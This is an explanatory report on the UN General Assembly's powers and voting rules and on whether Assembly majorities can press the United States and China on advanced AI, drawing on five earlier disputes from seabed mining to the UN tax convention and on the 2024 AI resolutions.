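# UN General Assembly majorities as pressure on the states that develop advanced AI

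## What a General Assembly majority can and cannot do

All 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) sit in its General Assembly, and each has one vote. The Assembly can debate almost any international question, and most of its resolutions are recommendations. It has adopted several on artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2024, and in 2025 it created a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments on the subject. Companies in two member states, the United States and China, develop almost all of the leading AI models. The other 191 states hold nearly all the votes and will be affected by those models too. Some hold that Assembly majorities slowly shape how the United States and China behave, while others hold that a majority confers only a kind of legitimacy, which a great power can ignore.

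### Who develops advanced AI, and who bears the risk

A developer state is one where the most capable AI models are developed, at present chiefly the United States and China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by the Assembly's own experts, states that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, the big installations of specialised chips on which companies train and run models. China had 15%, and the rest of the world shared 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35, and those everywhere else 13. The computing shares are estimates because they leave out clusters that outsiders do not know about, but the gap between second place and third is wide.

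A few other governments have narrower power through their authority over a key chip supplier. ASML in Europe dominates the market for the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and TSMC in East Asia dominates the manufacture of the chips. Such a government can use export policy to slow a developer state down, but this gives it no extra voting weight in the Assembly.

By the Panel's count, private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. An Assembly resolution addresses governments, which would then have to act on these companies. The important part of that step is the risk choice, meaning a developer state's decision that changes the chance or size of AI harm. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a United States executive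 order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Making access compulsory would have been a different risk choice, as would doing nothing.

Countries that have no such companies also have reason to care about the risks of advanced AI. The Panel warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing their risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Novices could use AI in cyberattacks or in biotechnology, and no one has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, went a little further in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause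 catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Borders offer little protection against either. An engineered disease would spread to countries where hardly anyone had used the model that helped to design it, including some with the weakest hospitals. The Panel finds the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse for a similar reason, because it has less capacity to absorb and repair the damage.

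The gains spread across borders much less easily. Profits, tax revenue and military advantage go first to the country that hosts the companies, and the Panel finds that access to AI tools does not by itself bring equal benefit, because a country also needs data, skills and working institutions. A developer state that is considering a faster release with a small chance of disaster weighs its own gains against its own expected losses, and counts other states' losses only as far as it chooses. A risk that seems acceptable to the United States or China may therefore be a bad one for a country that would receive little of the benefit but suffer a full share of the harm. Most such countries cannot check how large the risk is, because they depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

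A non-developer state with this kind of exposure may still care less about limits on advanced AI than about capacity-building, the UN's term for help in acquiring the computing power, skills and institutions to use, build and govern the technology. A large Assembly majority can therefore support access to AI rather than limits on it.

### What the Assembly can decide

Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it to member states. Articles 11, 13 and 14 grant similar powers in particular fields, including the principles of disarmament, the development of international law, and situations likely to harm the general welfare. A recommendation creates no legal duty to comply, even for a government that voted for it. When a question of peace and security requires action, Article 11 obliges the Assembly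 to refer it to the Security Council, the 15-member body whose resolutions can bind states. The United States and China are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto its decisions. The Council can therefore order either of them to change course on AI only if that state supports the resolution or lets it pass.

Some Assembly decisions take effect without anyone's further agreement. The *General Assembly* entry in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the regular budget, elections to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. Under Article 17, the Assembly divides the organisation's expenses among the members, who must pay their shares. Under Article 19, a state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

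For AI, the Assembly's more useful power is in Article 22, which lets it establish any subsidiary organs it thinks necessary. It established the Scientific Panel in 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 over a United States objection. At the same meeting, it noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below the Article 19 limit.

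A General Assembly majority can create a body to study AI, choose its members and fund it from the UN budget, and no developer state can veto any of this. But it cannot make a company hand over its safety tests, or make the company's government demand them. The Assembly's binding powers concern the UN itself, while almost all AI risk arises outside it.

### How a draft becomes a resolution

A resolution begins as a draft that one member state, the sponsor, writes and circulates. Other states may join as co-sponsors. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide for organisers of model UN conferences, sets out the steps. The sponsor formally submits the draft under an item on the Assembly's agenda. The Secretariat then translates it into the six official languages, which takes at least three days, and every delegation must have the text by the day before the Assembly acts on it. Most of the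 bargaining happens in informal meetings, before or after the sponsor submits the draft.

Many drafts go first to one of six main committees. All 193 member states have a seat on each committee. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, the Second with economic questions and the Fifth with the budget. A committee approves a draft and sends it to the plenary, the full Assembly, for the final decision. Sponsors can also take a draft directly to the plenary, usually after negotiating the text. If the draft would cost money, the Secretary-General must first estimate the expense and the Fifth Committee must have a chance to comment on it.

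States often vote on the same text twice, first in committee and then in the plenary. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2019* (2019) shows that the count tends to change little between the two votes. A draft on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East drew 172 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions in committee, then 175, 2 and 3 in the plenary. A more divisive draft on nuclear proliferation in the region went from 151–6–22 to 152–6–24. A committee vote is therefore a good forecast of the final one, and it gives a developer state some weeks' notice of a defeat. States also voted separately on two paragraphs of the proliferation draft, a procedure that lets a government reject a paragraph and still support the whole text.

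The Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote, or by consensus, which means that the chair asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the text and no state objects. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* puts the share at roughly 80%, while the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026) gives 72% for a recent session. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state may dislike several paragraphs, explain its reservations for the record and still let the text pass if it finds nothing bad enough to oppose. Any state can end the consensus by requesting a vote, even if the other 192 agree. It can also ask for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's position.

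Both sides bargain with that possibility in mind. A sponsor who wants consensus has to satisfy the most reluctant delegation, which gives each delegation something close to a veto over the wording. The *Action Phase* guide says some powerful governments may prefer consensus because in a vote they count for no more than the smallest and poorest member. But if a reluctant state holds out too long, the majority may call the vote, win it and withdraw the concessions it had offered. Sometimes the majority wants a vote just to show how isolated a government is.

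According to UN guidance, states are more likely to carry out a resolution they accepted by consensus than one a majority imposed. That may well be true, but the comparison is unfair because texts that ask for little are both the most likely to win consensus and the easiest to carry out. When a developer state joins a consensus on AI, it may have made a real concession, or the text may have contained nothing it would refuse. Readers can tell which only from the wording and the negotiating history.

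### Counting the votes

When the Assembly votes, Article 18 of the Charter requires a simple majority of "members present and voting" for ordinary questions and two thirds for "important questions". These include budgetary questions, elections to the main councils, the admission and expulsion of members, and recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. The Assembly can add categories by simple majority. A resolution on AI and economic development would ordinarily need only a simple majority, but one whose sponsor presented AI as a threat to international peace might need two thirds.

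Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, only states that vote yes or no count as voting, and a state that abstains is treated like one that is absent. The only check on absence is the quorum, which requires a majority of the members, currently 97, to be present for any decision.

A hypothetical draft resolution recommends that every state require independent tests before companies release their most capable models. Of the 193 members, 70 vote in favour, 40 vote against, 50 abstain and 33 are absent. The 160 states present meet the quorum. Under the rules, states that abstain do not count as voting, so a simple majority is 56 of 110 votes, and the draft passes with the support of 36% of the membership. If the Assembly had treated the matter as an important question, the draft would have needed two thirds of the 110 votes, or 74, and would have failed.

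If eight of the opponents abstain instead, the draft still has 70 votes in favour, but only 102 states are voting, and two thirds of 102 is 68. The draft now passes even under the stricter rule, without gaining any supporters. This is why sponsors try to persuade opponents at least to abstain. It is also a reason to read all the voting figures, because a resolution can pass by a wide margin while a large part of the membership takes no side. Readers also cannot tell from the total whether the United States or China voted in favour.

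### How a recommendation can matter in law

A non-binding General Assembly resolution may still help to create binding law. The leading statement on how this works is *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), by the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. In December 1994 the Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly may request such legal advice, called an advisory opinion, on any legal question. The Court confirmed that this applies even in fields where the Assembly can only make recommendations.

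Part of the answer depended on customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*. States that considered nuclear weapons illegal pointed to a long series of Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that declared their use unlawful. Their opponents replied that the resolutions were not binding and that many states, including some with nuclear weapons, had never approved them.

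The International Court of Justice took a middle position, finding that Assembly resolutions, "even if they are not binding, may sometimes have normative value", because they can be evidence that a rule exists or that states are coming to believe they are legally bound by one. Whether a given resolution has that value depends on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and a series of resolutions may show the belief developing over time. The judges found insufficient evidence in the resolutions on nuclear weapons. Several of these resolutions had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so they were a clear sign of deep concern but did not establish a shared belief that the weapons were illegal. The judges also noted that the 1961 resolution applied general rules of war to nuclear weapons, which the Assembly would not have needed to do if a specific prohibition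 had already existed. Several states also still held firmly to nuclear deterrence, which hindered the emergence of a new customary rule. The judges decided the central point by eleven votes to three, finding no comprehensive and universal prohibition in either custom or treaty, according to the United Nations summary of the opinion.

Abstentions, then, are left out when the Assembly calculates a majority, but they still matter in the legal assessment. In the invented case above, the 50 abstentions did nothing to stop the resolution, yet a court looking for a general belief among states would have to consider them along with the 40 votes against.

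The court's two criteria also conflict when applied to AI. Developer states are most likely to let a text through without a vote when its wording is soft, but soft wording is poor evidence of a legal duty. Firm wording tends to draw their opposition, which makes the conditions of adoption less favorable. A sponsor might argue instead that a resolution merely restates a duty that states already have. Several states argued this in the nuclear weapons case, maintaining that negative votes could not erase existing rules. Some also cited the Stockholm and Rio declarations of 1972 and 1992, under which a state must ensure that activities under its control do not damage the environment of other states. A similar principle for AI is conceivable, but those declarations concern the environment, and extending them to software would itself require the agreement that is missing.

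### Ways to press a developer state, and how to tell whether they work

The Assembly cannot give orders to a developer state, so any pressure has to influence that state's own calculations. It might do so in at least five ways.

- A lopsided recorded vote can cost a government reputation, particularly with countries whose support it wants on other matters.
- A common scientific assessment can make a danger harder to deny and can give officials inside the developer state something to cite.
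- New institutions can keep the subject on the agenda and bring the same governments back to answer for what they have done since the last meeting.
- Repeated resolutions can prepare later law, either as evidence of custom or as the first draft of a treaty.
- A forum that includes both developer states can help each to accept a limit that it would refuse alone, because it sees its rival accept the same one.

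The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), from an American group that advocates for the UN, credits Assembly resolutions with "important political and moral clout". They may have it, but clout is hard to observe, and a government's reputation can visibly suffer without the government changing any of its domestic rules. Unlike the other routes, the fifth can work even if a developer state doesn't care what the majority thinks. It requires only that each of the two prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that the Assembly be a better place to arrange this than a private meeting between them.

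The Assembly therefore influences a developer state only if that state makes a choice about risk that it would not have made without the Assembly. Voting for a resolution or creating a panel does not meet this test, though either may be a step towards meeting it. A new testing requirement would meet it if the Assembly helped bring the requirement about. So would a decision to keep a safeguard that the government had been about to drop. The Assembly's influence could also increase risk, if a government loosened its rules to show that the UN does not dictate its policy.

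Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the resolution, so any judgement about the resolution's effect rests on indirect evidence. Timing helps a little, but better evidence would be a draft rule that changed after an Assembly decision, officials who cited that decision when they argued for the change, or a commitment that ran against the state's evident commercial or military interest. Competing explanations are usually strong, because an accident, a company's lobbying, an election or a rival's new model can each move a government faster than an Assembly vote. The American order of June 2026 on access before release would count as an effect of the Assembly's work on AI only if there were reason to think that the White House would otherwise have asked the companies for something different.

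## How earlier majorities fared against states that held a technology or a market

Long before it took up AI, the General Assembly passed resolutions against the wishes of states that held a technology or a market. This section describes, in order of date, five disputes in which the majority wanted those states to stop doing something, pay for it or share the proceeds. The test in each is whether the states did anything they would not have done anyway. The disputes over climate and tax are still going on, so any verdict on them is provisional.

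### Deep-seabed mining, 1969

In the 1960s, companies in a few industrial countries began working out how to lift manganese nodules from the deep ocean floor. The nodules are potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper and cobalt, and most lie outside any state's waters. Developing countries feared that whoever had the machinery would take the best nodules before there were any rules for sharing them.

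On 15 December 1969 the Assembly passed resolution 2574 D, which declared that states and companies were bound to refrain from exploiting the international seabed until there was an international regime for it. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), gives the vote as 62 in favour, 28 against and 28 abstaining. The United States and most other industrial states voted against. Yes votes made up 69% of the votes that counted, which excluded abstentions, but only 53% of the states taking part. Most of the states with the machinery to exploit the seabed were not among the 62.

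Washington regarded the moratorium as a non-binding recommendation but stayed in the talks. Other parts of the same resolution asked a UN committee to draft principles for the seabed and to study what sort of international body might run it. The US State Department's *Airgram CA-1381 From the Department of State*, sent to the American mission in New York, shows officials preparing for the committee's meeting in March 1970. That December the UN General Assembly (1970) voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to adopt a Declaration of Principles that called the international seabed the common heritage of mankind. The United States voted for it, probably because the declaration left open who could mine and on what terms.

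Those terms came 12 years later, in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982. The convention put the international seabed under a new authority, limited production, and required mining companies to sell their technology to the authority's own mining arm and to developing countries. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany declined to sign. In 1994, after long talks, the majority gave up the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. Most industrial states then joined, though the US Senate has never approved the treaty.

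Congress had already passed its own law in 1980, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets a federal agency license American companies to mine in international waters. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* sets out the legal theory that the minerals are like fish on the high seas, and that anyone may take them if they claim no sovereignty over the seabed and show due regard for other users.

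For decades hardly anyone needed to rely on the theory. Metal prices fell in the 1980s, mines on land were cheaper, and no commercial seabed mining industry developed. A supporter of the Assembly could argue with some force that investors dislike doubtful title, and that the 1980 law left time for the treaty talks by barring commercial mining until 1988. But the delay did the companies little harm, because none of them was ready to mine at a profit.

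The position has changed now that governments want the metals for strategic reasons. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under the 1980 law to mine in international waters, and Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects an American decision by mid-December 2026. The US government has already certified an exploration application from the company's US subsidiary. According to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), this was the first such certification since President Trump took office. The centre is one of two groups suing over it. Their complaint relies on the disclosure rules in the American statute, which an American court can apply, unlike a 1969 Assembly resolution.

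### Driftnet fishing, 1989 and 1991

A large driftnet hangs in the open sea like a curtain, sometimes thirty or forty miles long, and catches whatever swims into it. Fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used such nets in the Pacific for squid and tuna. The nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles, and caught salmon that American and Canadian fishermen regarded as theirs.

General Assembly resolution 44/225, of December 1989, called for a moratorium on driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992, with an exception, according to FAO (1991), the UN's food agency. Fishing could continue in a region if the states concerned agreed on effective conservation measures, based on sound joint analysis of the data. This put the burden of proof on the fishing states, and they did not meet it. Resolution 46/215, of December 1991, removed the exception. Under the text reproduced by Refworld, a UN document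 archive, states were to halve their driftnet effort by 30 June 1992 and stop altogether by 31 December.

The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. The 1991 text had no enforcement clause, but the Bangor Daily News reported at the time that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had all opposed a ban, agreed to abide by it. The big Pacific fleets then largely stopped. A 1996 UN report still recorded the Assembly's deep concern about continuing breaches, and a 1997 UN report noted both calls for "appropriate sanctions" and a growing number of states with laws to enforce the ban. Compliance was imperfect, but this is easily the best result of the five.

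It is unclear how much of this was due to the Assembly, because American trade pressure began earlier. A 1987 law allowed the United States to threaten a ban on fish imports from countries that refused to let it monitor their driftnet fleets. In November 1991, about a month before the Assembly adopted the second resolution, Japan announced in an understanding with Washington that it would end the practice. Taiwan is perhaps the most telling case, because it accepted the same deadline as Japan despite having no seat at the UN. Dependence on the American market can explain that far better than diplomatic embarrassment in New York.

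In 1992 Congress went further with the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, whose penalties included sanctions and the loss of port privileges, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry. The three fleets had already promised to stop, so the Act can help explain why they kept the promise but not why they made it. Congress wrote in the Act's findings, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces, that the United States should act to ensure that the UN moratorium took effect on time. The US State Department's *U.S. to Enforce Moratorium on Driftnet Fishing* (1993), which announced how American patrols would treat suspected vessels, also cited the Assembly's resolution as the rule the United States was enforcing.

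The Assembly supplied a date and a definition that applied to every fleet in every ocean, and it made the American measures easier to defend. In September 1991 a trade panel had found that an American ban on Mexican tuna, imposed to protect dolphins, broke world trade rules. A government that wanted to restrict imports to protect marine life therefore had good reason to look for a standard that the whole UN had accepted.

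The Mediterranean offers a rough comparison, because the same resolution applied there but the pressure was weaker. Italian boats kept using large driftnets for years after 1992. The United States did not begin the sanctions procedure against Italy until 1996, and did so only because conservation groups had won a court order. A European Union ban took effect in 2002. Under the same resolution, the fleets' conduct varied with enforcement. The relative influence of the Assembly and the United States cannot be quantified, but American market power looks like the main reason the Pacific fleets stopped, with the Assembly making the ban general and respectable.

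### Human cloning, 2005

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Almost every government agreed with that aim, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban therapeutic cloning as well, in which researchers make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never implant it. Britain, South Korea, China, Singapore and several other states permitted that research and rejected the wider ban. The treaty talks collapsed and produced only a non-binding declaration.

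The Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions, approved the draft UN Declaration on Human Cloning in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. Under its central clause, states should prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). A government that considered stem-cell research compatible with human dignity could read this as permission to continue. On 8 March the full Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent (The Washington Times, 2005). The 84 states in favour made up 44% of the 191 members.

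The states that allowed the research disregarded the declaration. British diplomats called it a weak political statement and said it would not change British policy, and South Korea and China took similar positions. Two months later, a team in Newcastle working under a British licence announced that it had cloned a human embryo. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) had already reported, after the committee vote, opponents' argument that so many votes against and abstentions left the text without political weight. The International Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about the nuclear weapons resolutions.

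The majority against human cloning failed even though it included a great power. President Bush applauded the declaration, and according to The Washington Times, the United States had worked for it behind the scenes. But the United States, the declaration's chief backer, never threatened British or Korean trade over stem cells, and it had not enacted the ban it was asking other countries to adopt. Bills to outlaw all human cloning passed the House of Representatives in 2001 and 2003 but stalled in the Senate.

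### Climate duties and the World Court, 2023–2026

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with about 300,000 people, instead asked the Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on what states must do to protect the climate and what follows legally if they fail. This approach suits a majority that faces powerful opponents, because no state can veto the request. The opinion is not binding, but it gives governments and judges the Court's interpretation of duties that states already have.

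Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates* traces the idea of asking the Court about climate change to 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific, who began lobbying Pacific governments in 2019. Vanuatu took up the proposal in 2021, and the Assembly adopted the request without a vote in March 2023. Large emitters could accept a resolution that only asked a question. Many of them then argued before the Court that the climate treaties already contained all the relevant duties. Ninety-six states and 11 international organisations took part in the case.

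In July 2025 the judges went further, finding unanimously that states have a duty to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions and may be legally responsible if they do not, as IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* summarises it. A state that breaches its duty may have to stop the wrongful conduct, guarantee not to repeat it and repair the harm, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

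Vanuatu returned to the Assembly to seek a resolution endorsing the opinion. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026) reported that the United States campaigned against it this time. The resolution passed on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026) names the eight as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen; China, the largest emitter, did not vote against it.

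The sponsors won their large margin by weakening the text. The draft was toned down under pressure from major emitters, France 24 reported in *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing* (2026). The resolution kept the legal principle, but the Secretary-General, who is to report on the subject in 2027, is barred from assessing whether particular states comply. The campaign group Climate Rights International criticised this restriction in *UN* (2026) on the day of the vote.

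States' conduct since the opinion shows little sign of its influence. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, having given notice a year earlier. Six days after the opinion, its environment agency proposed repealing the finding that underlies federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, and it completed the repeal in February 2026. China announced in September 2025 that it would cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute reduction, but the Paris timetable already required a new target that year. In *COP31 failed in Antalya. Nairobi is where we can start fixing it*, a post for a campaign group that wants tax reform to help close the gap in climate finance, Chaparro-Hernandez (2026) judged the November 2026 UN climate conference a failure.

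Sixteen months is a short time for a legal opinion to have an effect. It is more likely to have influence through national courts, where judges can cite it against their own governments and issue binding orders. This would work best in countries whose governments obey their courts on such questions. It would have much less effect on a large emitter that has withdrawn from the treaties or whose judges do not rule against the state.

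### The UN tax convention, 2022–2026

A majority's other tool is to mandate treaty talks. The Assembly can create a negotiating committee, set its deadline and adopt the final text without the consent of the states the treaty is meant to restrain. Those states can then decline to join, as every nuclear-armed state has done with the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

In tax, the holders are the rich countries where most multinational companies have their headquarters, above all the United States. Under rules dating from the 1920s, a country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. A software firm can therefore earn large sums from a country's residents and owe that country little tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, has led efforts to reform these rules. Its 2021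 deal, which more than 135 countries joined, included a global minimum tax of 15%. Developing countries complained that they still had too little say (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*), and the 54 states of the African Group, led by Nigeria, took the issue to the Assembly.

The votes unfolded as follows.

| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Begin talks on tax cooperation | Adopted without a vote |
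| November 2023 | British amendment, in the Second Committee | 55–107–16 (rejected) |
| November 2023 | Draft terms for a convention, in the Second Committee | 125–48–9 |
| December 2023 | The same resolution, in the full Assembly | 111–46–10 |
| December 2024 | Open negotiations on a convention | 119–9–43 |

The committee figures for 2023 come from VATupdate's *UN Second Committee approves draft resolutions on international tax cooperation* (2023), and the Assembly figures come from the UN General Assembly's own record, *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2023). Votes against fell from 46 in 2023 to nine in 2024, but separate votes on two paragraphs of the 2024 resolution drew 49 and 48 votes against, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). About 40 governments therefore voted against parts of the text and abstained on the whole.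 Most European Union members had moved from opposition to abstention. They still disliked the mandate, but they could see that the talks would go ahead and preferred to take part.

At the first session, in February 2025, the US representative called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach" and announced that the United States would take no further part, would reject the outcome and would welcome other states joining it in opposition (Shrier, *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, 2025). The American delegates then walked out (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025*, 2025), but no other state joined them that week.

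The remaining delegations spent much of the session debating how to take decisions. France, with Britain and three other European states, proposed that the committee act by consensus. Ghana replied that this would keep developing countries at the margins, and the proposal lost by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions. The committee must now try for consensus first. If that fails, a protocol, meaning an additional agreement with more detailed rules, needs two thirds of the votes, while the convention itself appears to need only a simple majority. Singapore warned that tax rules decided by a simple majority would not be widely adopted. That objection is hard to answer, but so is Ghana's, because under consensus the states that gain most from the present rules could preserve them indefinitely.

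Progress on substance has been slow. In November 2025 the delegates argued over a one-sentence article on which countries may tax a business. The draft based the right on where value is created, where the market is and where revenue arises. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025), the African Group wanted to replace "and" with "or" so that a country could qualify on any one criterion, a change that could affect a good deal of revenue. In August 2026 the talks moved to line-by-line drafting, which Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged a procedural gain without a breakthrough on substance. According to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, a revised draft of 16 November left several of the main questions open. The sixth session opened in Nairobi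 on 30 November and runs until 10 December. Three more sessions are due in 2027 before the text goes to the Assembly that September.

Meanwhile the United States got what it wanted outside the UN. Congress had drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes on American companies it considered unfair. In June 2025 the other members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the global minimum tax, and Congress dropped the measure. A wider OECD arrangement followed, which Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) contrasts with the open negotiations at the UN. The exemption took months to arrange and has so far had more effect than four years of UN votes.

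The convention could still matter without the United States. Countries where American companies sell their services can tax those sales under domestic law, a means of pressure that the opponents of driftnets and cloning lacked. A treaty would let many of these countries impose such taxes together and on the same terms, which might make it harder to retaliate against any one of them. The main uncertainty is whether they would stay united if the United States threatened tariffs, and the voting record doesn't settle that.

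### What statistical studies add

Case histories can show how a particular resolution worked, but not how often resolutions work. There is extensive quantitative research on the Assembly, but most of it uses votes to measure which governments side with one another. Few studies directly test whether the Assembly's resolutions change what governments do. The closest evidence concerns the former UN Commission on Human Rights, a smaller body that could publicly condemn a government but not punish it.

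In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied how governments in 145 countries behaved after criticism from the Commission, Amnesty International or the Western press between 1975 and 2000. Criticized governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but killings, torture and disappearances continued and sometimes increased. One interpretation is that a government under pressure makes easy or visible changes and protects the practices it relies on to stay in power. These results need caution because critics tend to single out governments whose conduct is already getting worse, and a regression can only partly correct for that.

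*The Cost of Shame* (Lebovic and Voeten 2009) found that after the Commission condemned a country, multilateral lenders, particularly the World Bank, committed substantially less money to it. Total aid from individual governments did not change in the same way. Condemnation could therefore cost a country money, but only where an institution with funds to withhold acted on it. The driftnet case fits this pattern rather well. The finding also suggests that this kind of pressure has a limit, since a great power does not depend on World Bank loans.

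A powerful state can also influence the Assembly by using aid to reduce a majority before the vote. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, 2008) used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid bought votes, chiefly through grants and general budget support. Some resolutions may pass easily because such a state did not think them worth the expense of stopping, and its later compliance with those would be weak evidence of the Assembly's influence.

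### What set the driftnet case apart

Three conditions might explain the results, and all three were more or less present in the driftnet case. The table gives a judgement on each condition in each of the five disputes.

| Case | Enforcer with market power | Cost to the holders of complying | Could outsiders observe a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | None | Low for decades, now rising | Yes, ships must work at known sites |
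| Driftnets | The United States | Low for national economies, high for the fleets | Yes, though patrols had to find the boats |
| Cloning | None | Moderate, a promising line of research | Poorly, outside licensed laboratories |
| Climate | None so far | Very high | Largely, through emissions data |
| Tax | None so far, and the United States uses its market against the majority | High | Laws yes, company profits less so |

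The driftnet case differs from the others most clearly in having had an enforcer. Outsiders can also observe seabed mining and national emissions, but this has not been enough to restrain anyone. It also matters that states give up little by complying, as the long period of little activity on the seabed suggests, but this makes a success less impressive. In the driftnet case, the losses fell on fishing companies in countries that sold far more valuable goods to the United States, so a threat to that trade could outweigh them. It would be much harder to find a threat that outweighed what the United States would lose by changing its energy or tax policy, and no Assembly majority has yet had one.

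This section covers these five cases because they are well documented and because in each one a majority faced identifiable states that held a technology or a market. A different five might lead to different conclusions. The selection is especially likely to miss successes in which a government changed course before anyone called a vote. Because only one of the five is a clear success, we also cannot tell whether an enforcer would have been enough if compliance had been expensive or breaches hard to detect.

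## March to July 2024: the US-led and China-led resolutions

The first General Assembly resolutions on AI were proposed by states that develop it. The United States introduced a general text on AI in March 2024, and China introduced another in July. Each co-sponsored the other's draft, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. In the seabed, climate and tax disputes, by contrast, an Assembly majority put pressure on states that would have preferred no resolution.

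### How the American draft gathered 123 sponsors

The American draft grew out of an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the federal government and told the administration to lead work on an international framework. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note for the American Society of International Law, traces the resolution's key phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", to that order. Biden's officials told reporters that the resolution mirrored the order, according to Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024).

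Several of the best-known agreements on AI came from groups smaller than the Assembly. In November 2023, for example, 28 states and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. The United States and China both signed it, but most developing countries had no part in it. Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024) reports that the Biden administration turned to the UN after criticism on this point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Associated Press that the United States wanted "a truly global conversation" (SecurityWeek, *US Spearheads First UN Resolution on Artificial Intelligence*).

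The talks took about three months. An American official told the Associated Press that they included 42 hours of group negotiation and hundreds of hours with individual governments. Morocco worked with the United States from the first day, giving it a partner among the developing countries, and delegations suggested thousands of edits, according to The National's *UN adopts milestone resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Officials admitted to "lots of heated conversations" with Russia and China, but one said the United States had generally included most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested. The official did not list these edits and had reason to present the talks favorably, so it is unclear how much the three governments changed the text.

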